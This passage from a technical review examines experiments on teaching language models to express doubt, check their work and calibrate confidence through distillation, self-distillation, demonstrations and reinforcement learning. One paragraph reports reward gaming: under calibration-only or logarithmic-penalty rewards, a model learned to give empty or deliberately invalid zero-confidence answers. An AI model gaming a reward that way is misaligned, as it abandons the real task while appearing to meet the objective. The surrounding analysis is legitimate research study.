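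Randomizing 70% of the digits is a less harsh test than it looks, because the right digit is still the most likely one at each point. Suppose the right digit is 7. It is left unchanged 30% of the time, and a tenth of the random replacements are also 7s, so the student sees a 7 there 37% of the time and each other digit only 7% of the time. When all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time, and the student can learn only that digits are unpredictable. That would explain why accuracy held up at 70% and collapsed at 100%. The result shows that a student can learn from very noisy arithmetic, but not that the arithmetic is unimportant.

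The noise also corrupted the self-checks in the traces. A line such as "3 × 4 = 12, so that's correct" might become "8 × 4 = 71, so that's correct". A student that learned checking from these examples would have learned to accept wrong calculations. The good test scores suggest either that the student used a checking ability it already had, or that its checks did little to improve its answers. Li and colleagues measured only final answers, so their results don't show which is true.

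Training on traces with wrong final answers also did little harm, and Gandhi and colleagues found such examples useful as preparation for reinforcement learning. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) instead paired incorrect traces with correct answers. Small models trained on these pairs often gave right answers after faulty reasoning, so for these models at least, a correct answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

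Reordering or deleting steps did far more damage. When Li and colleagues deleted 67% of the steps, the student still learned to sound like a reasoning model. They report that it used keywords 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but its average accuracy was no better. The paper's counts suggest an even larger rise in keywords, from almost none to between 20 and 90 per answer, depending on the test.

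Shorter reasoning might explain part of that failure, since deleting steps also shortened the student's answers on most tests. The AMC 2023 results make this less likely. On that test, the student trained on cut traces wrote about as much as the one trained on intact traces (4,623 tokens against 4,838) and used twice as many keywords. But it solved 55% of the problems, while the other student solved 77.5% and the original model solved 67.5%.

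Shuffling provides even better evidence because it made answers longer. After training on traces with all the steps shuffled, the student wrote 18,054 tokens and 210 keywords per answer on AIME, compared with 13,088 and 143 after training on intact traces. But it lost most of the gain in accuracy. More than 92% of its answers opened with phrases like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It also referred to calculations it had never made.

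Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters more than its content. "Structure" must mean that each step responds to the ones before it, since a doubt about a calculation is useless without the calculation. But not every step is necessary. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) deleted 20% of the steps at random from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and a student trained on them scored 5% higher, in relative terms, on a difficult mathematics test. Similar deletions from the traces of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, did much more harm. DeepSeek-R1's traces apparently contain more repetition, so they can lose some steps and remain coherent.

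### Doubt written to a template

If coherent doubt is useful, a developer might try to script it. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) had GPT-4o, which does not normally reason at length, imitate a reasoning model. They prompted it to restate the problem, explore approaches, verify its results and combine them, marking each change of direction with a phrase such as "Wait", "Let me double-check" or "What if". They kept about 18,000 traces with correct answers and trained three student models on them. For comparison, they trained other copies of the same models on an equal number of R1 traces.

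| Student and test | Before training | R1 traces | Template traces | Template traces, wrong answers | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 36.4% | 68.4% | 64.2% | 48.2% | 40.6% |
| Ministral 8B, MATH-500 | 52.8% | 78.2% | 77.0% | 62.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH-500 | 76.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |

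Training on the template traces worked almost as well as training on the R1 traces. Qwen2.5-32B reached 46.7% on AIME after learning from GPT-4o's template traces. GPT-4o itself scored only 16.7% with the template, so the student cannot simply have copied its teacher's mathematical skill.

Lippmann and Yang attribute much of the gain to style, but their template also included instructions for GPT-4o to test intermediate results and consider alternatives. Following the template raised GPT-4o's score on MATH-500 from 75.4% to 81.2%, so the traces contained some real checking along with the phrases. The study also lacks a comparison with GPT-4o solutions to the same problems written without the template. Lippmann and Yang say they do not claim that style alone improves reasoning, since even their wrong-answer traces contain correct reasoning up to the answer.

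Lippmann and Yang's wrong-answer traces were much less useful than their correct ones, whereas Li and colleagues lost little by training on wrong answers. The kind of error may explain the difference. Li and colleagues used QwQ's own mistakes, in which the answer probably followed from the reasoning. Lippmann and Yang used GPT-4o-mini to change sound reasoning so that it ended in a wrong answer, which may have taught the student that its answer need not follow from its reasoning.

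Staged self-correction can make reasoning traces worse training data. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) wanted to stop competitors from copying a model by training on its outputs. They altered the internal activations of a teacher model, Gemma-3-12B, so that it wrote in one of four awkward styles while still mostly giving right answers. In the "dead-end" style, the teacher pursues a wrong approach, then backtracks and corrects itself. This style hurt MATH-500 performance the most for three of the four student models trained on the traces. Using another model to rewrite the traces in plain language restored their value as training data.

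The dead-end traces contained the corrective behaviour that developers want, but the teacher had been told to make the mistakes. A student that imitates these traces practises making an error before fixing it, on problems it might have solved directly. Ngo and Chattopadhyay also used a different baseline from Lippmann and Yang, comparing their students with ones trained on the same teacher's ordinary solutions. Training on dead-end traces could therefore be worse than training on ordinary solutions and still better than no training.

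### Training a model to stop doubting

Kim and colleagues also tested the opposite change, fine-tuning models to stop expressing doubt. They used fine-tuning because models could switch to synonyms when words of doubt were banned during generation. They told each model to "proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt", collected 800 of its correct answers and trained it on them without the instruction.

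| Model | Right answers on AIME 2024 before training (of 30) | After training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 24 (80.0%) | 13 (43.3%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15 (50.0%) | 9 (30.0%) |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 (16.7%) | 3 (10.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 (16.7%) | 1 (3.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 (13.3%) | 2 (6.7%) |

Every model got worse, even though each was trained only on its own correct answers. The two distilled models also became less likely to question a step when no error had been found. Kim and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt is part of these models' ability to reason.

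Differences in test settings may explain part of the largest fall. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 80% at its best setting, and the paper does not specify which setting produced the 43.3%. If it was temperature 0, the fair comparison is with the model's 50% at that temperature, and it solved two fewer problems rather than eleven.

The three Qwen base models raise another difficulty, because their answers rarely contained expressions of doubt even before fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B-Base still fell from five right answers to one. Either the drop was chance or something other than lost doubt caused it. For example, the selected answers may have been unusually short or come mostly from easy problems. Kim and colleagues could have checked this by also training each model on 800 of its ordinary answers.

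### A teacher that has seen the solution

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, by the same researchers and two others, includes that control. It studies self-distillation in which the teacher's extra information is a solution. For the student's answer y to a question x, training minimises

Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

where π gives the model's probabilities for the next token and c is the solution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is 0 when they match. Training changes only the student's side.

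Suppose the student would write "Wait" with probability 30% after a correct step. The teacher has the solution, which agrees with the step, and gives "Wait" a probability of only 3%, so training pushes the student towards 3%. The teacher could also teach well-placed doubt by making "Wait" more probable after a mistake, but the student expressed less doubt overall after training. The teacher's and student's predictions differed more at words of doubt than at the average token, by a factor of 1.9 for one form of "Wait" and 6.8 for one form of "Hmm".

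To see how the solution changes the teacher's writing, the researchers gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B different kinds of help on 100 problems it usually got wrong. The last column of the table shows their counts of doubt divided by length.

| Help given with the question | Right answers | Tokens | Words of doubt | Words of doubt per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
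| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The second row fits poorly with the researchers' inference that a model expresses less doubt when it has more information. When shown a short solution, the model more than doubled its accuracy but wrote nearly as many words of doubt as before. Doubt fell sharply only when the model also had a full line of reasoning to follow. Many of its expressions of doubt therefore seem to be part of how it usually works through a problem, whether or not it has good reason to be uncertain.

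The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Training on answers written without help lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 slightly, from 54.79% to 51.04%. Training on answers written with the full solution in view lowered it to 20.21%. The same training also lowered accuracy on the easier MATH-500, from 92.19% to 65.52%. The small drop after training on answers written without help shows that training on 800 of the model's own answers does not by itself do this much harm.

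Letting the student write its own answers during training did not solve the problem. The researchers trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems with SDPO, a self-distillation method in which the teacher scores each token of the student's attempt. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% in relative terms when the teacher's prompt included the full solution. Training on the same problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards right answers, raised accuracy slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. GPT-5.4 counted an average of 21 expressions of uncertainty per answer before training, 24 after GRPO and 9 after SDPO.

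An AIME problem about filling a grid of two rows and three columns with digits shows how this loss can lead to a wrong answer. The model trained with SDPO worked out that the top row must add up to 8 and each column to 9, but then ignored the top-row condition, counted ten possibilities for each column and answered 1,000. It checked its work only against the example in the question, which satisfies both conditions and so could not reveal the mistake. The model trained with GRPO kept the top-row condition, tried several more examples and gave the correct answer, 45.

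### Why the method helped in chemistry

In earlier work on chemistry questions, SDPO made answers much shorter and more accurate than GRPO did. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* attributes the difference between these results and those in mathematics to the variety of the problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and the test questions came from the same set. Once a student model has learned to calculate a molecular weight, it can use the same method on the next molecule with little need for doubt. The mathematics tests included kinds of problem that the student had not seen in training.

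This explanation fits the imitation gap described earlier. On a narrow set of tasks, the student can learn the teacher's extra information in training, which justifies the confidence it has copied. On unfamiliar problems, it still has the teacher's confidence but lacks the knowledge to support it.

The researchers tested the idea by training Qwen3-8B, with its long-reasoning mode switched off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, further shortening began to hurt its training scores relative to GRPO's. On new problems, SDPO harmed performance most when trained on the fewest problems, as the explanation predicts.

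The experiment is an indirect test because it varied the number of problems rather than the number of types. Chemistry may also differ from mathematics in other ways. Many chemistry questions require a fact or a fixed procedure, which a solution can supply directly, while competition problems often require searching for an approach. A more direct test would be to train a model with SDPO on five of the six types of chemistry question and test it on the sixth.

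### Lost doubt or shorter reasoning?

The solution-guided answers that preceded the drop to 20.21% contained less doubt, but they were also much shorter. Words of doubt fell 21-fold between the first and last rows of the table above, from 182.5 to 8.8. Length fell sevenfold, so the rate of doubt per token fell only threefold. The short answers may also have skipped the search for an approach, since the solution had supplied one. Any of these changes could have caused the drop.

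To isolate the effect of doubt, the researchers ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, A, which is positive if the attempt scored above the average for that problem and negative if it scored below. Training makes tokens more likely when A is positive and less likely when it is negative. The researchers replaced A with min(A, −0.5) at every listed word, so training made "wait" less likely even when it appeared in a correct attempt. Accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO.

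The penalty experiment shows that training against these words can cause harm, but answers became shorter in this experiment too. It also didn't test a penalty on ten equally common words unrelated to doubt. Shorter reasoning may not be a rival explanation, however. If "wait" makes a model start another check, removing the word will shorten the answer by removing that check, and the missing check will cause the harm.

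The study also argues that SDPO targets doubt in particular, because the counts of the ten words changed 30 to 40 times as much as the average word's count. But the ten words are very common, and the average word in a large vocabulary is rare. If every answer became half as long with no other change, a word used 50 times would lose 25 uses, while a word used once would lose half a use on average. Comparing rates per 1,000 tokens would have been more informative.

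Adding doubt back to the teacher's answers helped its students only a little when the teacher could still see the solution. After the researchers told the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible, its use of words expressing doubt rose from 4.7 to 10.1 per 1,000 tokens, compared with 14.0 when it worked unaided. Its answers grew only to 3,098 tokens. Students trained on these answers did slightly better than the earlier students but still became much worse at mathematics.

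Shorter reasoning is not always harmful. With Qwen3-8B's long-reasoning mode off, SDPO halved the length of the model's answers. Accuracy rose from 67% to 73% on AMC 2023 but fell from 25% to 23% on the harder AIME 2024. *Hint Tuning* found that models used fewer tokens on problems they got right than on those they got wrong, and suggests that brevity results from success rather than causing it. With answers capped at 4,096 tokens during training, GRPO still outperformed SDPO on both AIME and AMC.

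Li and colleagues' altered traces come closest to showing which features of a trace matter. Their student model learned well from traces without keywords, as long as the steps remained, and gained little from long, keyword-filled traces with the steps out of order. Neither the keywords nor the length seems to make a trace useful. It is more likely that the useful part is what the model does after expressing doubt, such as trying another approach or returning to an earlier step, provided it responds to what came before.

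That conclusion combines experiments on different student models. Li and colleagues' model had not learned to reason at length before training, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B already had this habit, which the self-distillation study removed. A direct test would be to take the 800 long answers that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote without help, remove the words of doubt but keep every recheck and change of approach, and train the model on the result. Accuracy near 51% would mean that the model doesn't need the words, while a fall towards 20% would mean that it needs them to start its checks.

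## Experiments that add rewards after demonstrations

Many researchers use demonstrations to get a behaviour started, then a reward to teach the model when to use it. They combine the two because imitation copies useless checks along with useful ones, and a reward can reinforce only checks that the model already makes.

### Why one model improved and another did not

Gandhi and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning to train two models of similar size on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models earned 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one, and 0.1 for correct formatting. Both started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

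Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from around step 30, as verification and backtracking became more common. Even before training, it verified and backtracked more than Llama-3.2-3B and the far larger Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.2-3B did little of either at any stage. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and instead tried one combination after another until it found the answer. Counting words of doubt would not have detected this kind of checking.

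To test whether the missing behaviours explained Llama's poor progress, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed chosen behaviours. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of these before reinforcement learning, and Llama then matched Qwen. They also tried two control sets without reasoning, one with the reasoning left empty and one with placeholder text as long as the real traces. Llama stayed at 30–35% with either control, so extra length alone did not explain the improvement.

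Examples with only wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones, but the checks in them may still have been correct. A Countdown trace can try 30 + 4 − 3, correctly note that 31 is not 32, make several more correct checks and still never find the solution. Gandhi and colleagues do not report how many of the checks were correct, so the result does not show whether examples with incorrect checks would work as well.

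The controls also can't separate the effect of backtracking from that of reasoning about Countdown, because the placeholder text contained neither and all five sets of behavioural examples included backtracking. Direct solutions without backtracking would have been a better comparison. In a second experiment, which comes closer to this, Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in verification, backtracking and two other behaviours, or on the same amount of text with little of them. After reinforcement learning, only the model trained on the first set performed about as well as Qwen. However, another model had rewritten the documents, with instructions to include the behaviours in the first set, so the two sets may also have differed in other ways.

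The reward apparently selected among the behaviours shown in the demonstrations. When the examples showed all four behaviours, backtracking and verification became more common during reinforcement learning, while setting subgoals and working backwards from the target faded. Each of these last two persisted when the examples paired it only with backtracking.

### Why a reward needs a starting point

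In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the change in the weights is proportional to the average of

A(y) ∇ log p(y | x)

over the sampled attempts y at a question x. Here ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction that makes the attempt more probable, and A(y) is the attempt's advantage, positive for better attempts and negative for worse ones. If no attempt contains a check, nothing in this average can reinforce checking for having helped.

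Gandhi and colleagues sampled four attempts per puzzle. A group of four will include a check only 0.4% of the time if the model checks its work in one attempt in 1,000, but 59% of the time if it checks in one attempt in five. The attempt with the check must also do better than expected, or training will make the check less likely.

This makes rare behaviours slow but not impossible to learn, because a model gives almost every continuation some small probability. Gandhi and colleagues' statement that reinforcement learning can only amplify existing behaviour is best read as a claim about training runs of realistic length. A thousand demonstrations of a rare behaviour can replace a very long search for it through reinforcement learning.

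### What each stage contributes

To separate the effects of demonstrations and reward, researchers need to test a model with neither, with each alone and with both. Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *SkillFactory*, using demonstrations made from each model's own work. They sampled 64 attempts at each puzzle, had the model judge whether each attempt was right, and kept only the judgements that agreed with the answer key. To make a demonstration, they joined several attempts, each followed by its judgement, with phrases such as "My previous answer was incorrect. I will now try again." Every demonstration ended with a right answer.

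These traces reduce exposure bias because they contain mistakes the model makes itself. But the model had written the attempts independently, so a second attempt in a trace did not draw on the failure of the first, and only the judgements were based on what came before.

Sprague and colleagues used puzzles with three numbers for both the demonstrations and the reward. The table shows accuracy on harder puzzles with four to six numbers.

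| Model | Neither | Demonstrations only | Reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.9% | 2.8% | 15.8% | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 28.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 23.6% | 37.5% | 51.1% | 65.3% |

In the smallest model, demonstrations alone added 0.9 points and reward alone added 13.9, but together they added 23.2, which is 8.4 more than the sum of their separate gains. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' account, in which demonstrations are useful mainly because they give the model behavior that the reward can reinforce.

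For the two larger models, by contrast, demonstrations alone added about 14 points each, and the gain from both stages together was close to the sum of the separate gains. Sprague and colleagues had expected fine-tuning only to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but here it also improved accuracy directly. The smallest model benefited from adding demonstrations on puzzles with four numbers, where it solved 42.1% with both stages and 18.7% with reward alone, but not on puzzles with six numbers, where the figures were 13.9% and 14.1%.

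Sprague and colleagues also tried STaR, an older method that trains a model on its own right answers. After the same reinforcement learning, the smallest model reached 9.7% with STaR, less than with reward alone. Training a model on its own right answers therefore does not explain the benefit of the SkillFactory traces, which also include failed attempts and judgements.

Accuracy after fine-tuning was a poor predictor of accuracy after reinforcement learning. The smallest model scored 11.7% after fine-tuning on traces from DeepSeek-R1, four times its score after fine-tuning on SkillFactory traces, which came from the model itself. After reinforcement learning, it scored 21.2% with the R1 traces and 25.1% with the SkillFactory traces.

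The best source of demonstrations depended on how many were used. Sprague and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a broader set of problems and tested it on four mathematics and science benchmarks. Training with rewards alone gave an average score of 38.0%. Adding 1,000 demonstrations built from the model's own attempts, some of them written with hints at the answer, raised the average to 42.1%, while adding 1,000 from the stronger model QwQ lowered it to 33.5%. With 10,000 demonstrations, the average was 42.5% using QwQ's and 40.6% using the model's own.

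Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a similar two-stage method in *S2R*. Their traces alternate between solutions and checks until a solution passes its check, and traces for harder problems contain more failed attempts. As in VeriFY, the fine-tuning loss leaves out the wrong answers.

For Llama-3.1-8B, most of the gain came from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 48.0% at the start, 49.6% after training on 4,614 demonstrations and 55.0% after reinforcement learning. Its average over seven tests was 36.6%, 36.7% and 40.3% at the same stages. But for Qwen2-7B, the demonstrations alone raised the average from 35.3% to 42.4%.

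The best-known S2R result is a rise from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to 3,111 starting examples and describe reinforcement learning as a further step. However, the same model reached 80.2% after training on an equal amount of data from QwQ-32B-Preview. That is only seven fewer problems out of 500, so the special design of the S2R traces explains little of the rise. QwQ's traces also contain plenty of checking, so this comparison cannot show whether the checking produced the improvement.

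### Whether the checks get better

A model can become more accurate by making better first attempts, without getting better at checking them. Ma and colleagues relied mostly on the reward stage to teach self-correction, because Kumar and colleagues had found in 2024 that supervised fine-tuning usually fails to teach it. Kumar and colleagues describe two problems with imitation. One is exposure bias, and the other is that fine-tuning can make a model settle on one way of correcting itself that often does not work on new problems. Their reinforcement learning method, SCoRe, instead has the model practise correcting its own attempts and rewards the results.

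Adding rewards for correct answers may not make a model better at checking its answers. *Learning to Self-Verify*, published in February 2026, found that training a model to answer better did not improve its checking, but training it to check did improve its answers.

One response is to reward the checks directly. Ma and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a point for each correct solution and each correct verdict, and deducted a point for each wrong one. The model averaged 38.2% over the seven tests, below the 40.3% it averaged when only the final answer was rewarded. Rewarding accurate verdicts therefore did not produce the most accurate answers, at least when every intermediate solution was rewarded too.

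Sprague and colleagues evaluated the verdicts after both stages of training. They report two F1 scores for each task, one for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong ones. An F1 score is 1 if the model finds every case without false alarms. The last column shows how often the verdicts were correct, calculated from the two scores on the assumption that both come from the same set of checks.

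| Task | F1, right answers | F1, wrong answers | Correct verdicts (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, three numbers | 0.96 | 0.92 | about 95% |
| Countdown, four numbers | 0.65 | 0.97 | about 94% |
| Making words from scrambled letters | 0.34 | 0.82 | about 72% |
| Three-digit multiplication | 0.35 | 0.81 | about 71% |

On three-number Countdown, the kind of puzzle used in training, the model clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It could not have scored well on both by repeating a fixed phrase of approval or rejection.

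Sprague and colleagues take the scores above 0.8 in the third column as evidence that the model correctly rejects wrong answers on the other tasks too. But a model that rejected every answer would also score high if most of its answers were wrong (0.89 if 80% were wrong). On the word and multiplication tasks, the published scores could come from verdicts no more accurate than rejecting every answer, although the model did approve some right answers.

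### A reward for honest confidence

A reward that depends only on the answer gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. If q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 90% confidence, its reward is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 when the answer is right and −0.9² = −0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27. If the model states 60%, the rewards are 0.84 and −0.36, and the average is 0.36, the highest possible for any stated confidence.

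For an answer with probability p of being right and stated confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when q equals p, so the average reward for a given answer is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. The remaining p² grows with p, so the model also gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

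Rewarding calibration alone fails. When Damani and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which were perfectly calibrated because they were always wrong.

The choice of penalty also matters because a logarithmic penalty can favor deliberately wrong answers. Under this penalty, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.27 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. In a simple guessing game, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give invalid answers almost every time, while one trained with the Brier penalty guessed correctly 34.4% of the time. The problem did not appear on HotpotQA, where the model trained with the logarithmic penalty answered 59.5% of questions correctly.

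In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| The same reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

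The higher AUROC shows that the model with the Brier penalty did more than lower its confidence uniformly. It also did more than detect missing evidence, because the test questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them.

Even without the penalty, the model may have had information about whether its answers were right. When it was rewarded only for right answers, its stated confidence was no better than chance, but the average probability of the answer's tokens gave an AUROC of 0.72. The penalty may therefore have taught the model to report a signal that it already had but did not use after ordinary reinforcement learning. Instructing the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

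The penalty improved discrimination less in other models. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, it cut OLMo-2-7B's calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 but raised its AUROC only from 0.51 to 0.58. For Qwen3-8B, the error fell from 0.36 to 0.23 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58. Much of the improvement in these two models was probably a general reduction in overconfidence.

### Demonstrating how to look for errors

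Demonstrations can help with this reward too. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, its analyses of uncertainty stayed generic and rarely mentioned particular solution steps. They therefore had DeepSeek-R1 critique 500 of the untrained model's solutions step by step, then fine-tuned the model on the solutions and critiques before reinforcement learning. The examples contained no confidence scores.

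The additional stage raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78 and reduced calibration error from 0.10 to 0.08. Accuracy hardly changed, at 72.2% compared with 72.7%. This resembles the division of labour that Schulman proposed. DeepSeek-R1's demonstrations taught the student how to look for weak steps, but they could not transfer DeepSeek-R1's own confidence as a number, so the student learned numerical confidence from rewards on its own answers.

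Damani and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on the demonstrations without the reward, so it is uncertain how much each stage contributed. The demonstrations also caused a problem on questions outside mathematics, where the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Its accuracy on those questions was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the demonstrations. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

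To test whether written analysis helps predict if an answer is right, Damani and colleagues trained separate classifiers to make that prediction. Some read the outputs of the model trained with the Brier penalty, including its analysis but not its confidence score. Others read the ordinary model's outputs, which had no analysis. The analysis helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but one with 7 billion did about as well without it. The larger classifier could apparently detect the same warning signs in the solution itself, so the analysis may make an answer's weaknesses easier to see without revealing new ones.

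### Rewards for abstaining

A reward can also teach a model when to decline a question. Damani and colleagues tested a common scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores p on average, so it should answer only when p is above 0.5. The earlier 100-question example, which gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, sets the same threshold, because answering then scores 2p − 1 on average, which is above 0 only when p is above 0.5. Developers can raise the threshold by giving more points for "I don't know". If it scores 0.8 in the first scheme, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

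Such a reward teaches the model whether its confidence is above or below the threshold, but not the difference between 55% and 95% confidence, since the best response is to answer in both cases. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA, ten times that of the model trained with the Brier penalty, and an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for the Brier-trained model. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Damani and colleagues told the model never to abstain during the test and asked for a confidence score it had not learned to give.

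They also warn that rewarding abstention can interfere with learning. Once a model starts to decline hard questions, it attempts fewer of them, so it has fewer chances to discover a method that works. A confidence penalty avoids this because the model still has to answer. Abstain-R1 and KARL, two methods published in April 2026, also use rewards to teach abstention.

### Matching confidence to the model's own consistency

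*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) sets a different target for stated confidence. The model gives a confidence score for each sentence of its answer. The researchers then sample 20 more answers and estimate how consistently those answers support the sentence. A model is "faithful" if its stated confidence matches this consistency. A model that makes the same mistake every time should therefore state 100% confidence, so faithfulness does not protect against strong false associations.

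Liu and colleagues also began with demonstrations, fine-tuning each model on 1,800 of its own answers with the measured consistency as the confidence label. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that gave faithfulness a weight of 12, and right answers and calibration against accuracy a weight of 1 each.

Their new method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), also asks the model to predict how faithful its confidence scores were. If an attempt is more faithful than average, the method multiplies its credit for faithfulness by 1 + Z, where

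Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

A perfectly faithful attempt scores 1. Its credit is multiplied by 1.99 if the model predicted a score of 0.9, but by only 1.36 if the model predicted 0.2. Training therefore favours faithful attempts whose scores the model predicted accurately.

On a faithfulness measure where 1 is perfect, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.60 before training and 0.72 after the demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the score to 0.77, and RLMF to 0.84. The demonstrations therefore accounted for half of the total improvement under RLMF.

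Liu and colleagues report that RLMF beat ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%. The largest gain was for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.54 before training, 0.51 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 0.83 after RLMF. They note that ordinary reinforcement learning often made models produce gibberish, so some of this advantage may come from avoiding broken outputs. For Llama, the advantage was 9%, and it disappeared when the formula used the absolute difference in Z instead of the squared difference. Llama then scored 0.77, the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

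The faithfulness scores are also less impressive than they look. Liu and colleagues say that random or constant confidence scores 0.5, but this is true only of some constants, such as always stating 100%. Their measure is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and consistency, with each level of consistency weighted equally. If consistency ranges from 0 to 1, a model that always states 50% has an average gap of 0.25 and scores 0.75. Llama's 0.77 after ordinary reinforcement learning is barely above that, and its 0.84 with RLMF is a moderate improvement. However, RLMF did not simply teach the model to state a constant confidence. On PopQA, the factual questions used for training, Liu and colleagues found that RLMF worked about equally well at low, middle and high consistency, whereas always stating 50% would fit only the middle.

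## Direct comparisons of prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments described so far test one method at a time, so differences between their results may come from the models or the questions rather than the methods. A fair comparison requires teaching one model the same behaviour by different methods. Few studies do this for doubt, and those that do usually leave out one of the three methods.

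### Teaching GPT-3 in two ways

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) taught GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions, once by fine-tuning and once with examples in the prompt.

They wrote programs to generate questions for 21 tasks, such as adding, rounding or naming a prime number below some limit, and divided each task into sub-tasks by the size and format of the numbers. For training they used tasks built on addition and subtraction. GPT-3 answered 100 questions from each sub-task, and its accuracy on that sub-task became the confidence label for each answer. If it got 19 of the 100 right, all 100 answers, right or wrong, received the label "19%". This produced about 10,000 examples.

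These labels apply to a type of question rather than to each answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an easy problem like 10 × 10 could get a low label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplication. *ConfTuner* (2025) objects that such labels unrealistically assume equal uncertainty across a category. The problem also appeared in training. After about 2,700 examples, GPT-3 kept getting closer to the labels, but its confidence in individual answers stopped improving, so Lin and colleagues ended training there.

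They tested the model on two new sets of questions, one on multiplication and division and the other made up of questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". GPT-3 was much more accurate on the second set than on the training questions, with a median accuracy across sub-tasks of 65% compared with 21%. A model that repeated the confidence levels typical of its training examples would therefore be badly underconfident there. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

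| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to write a percentage | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Fine-tuned to write one of five words | 0.290 | 0.127 |
| Fine-tuned to label answers true or false (probability of "True") | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens, no fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.104 |
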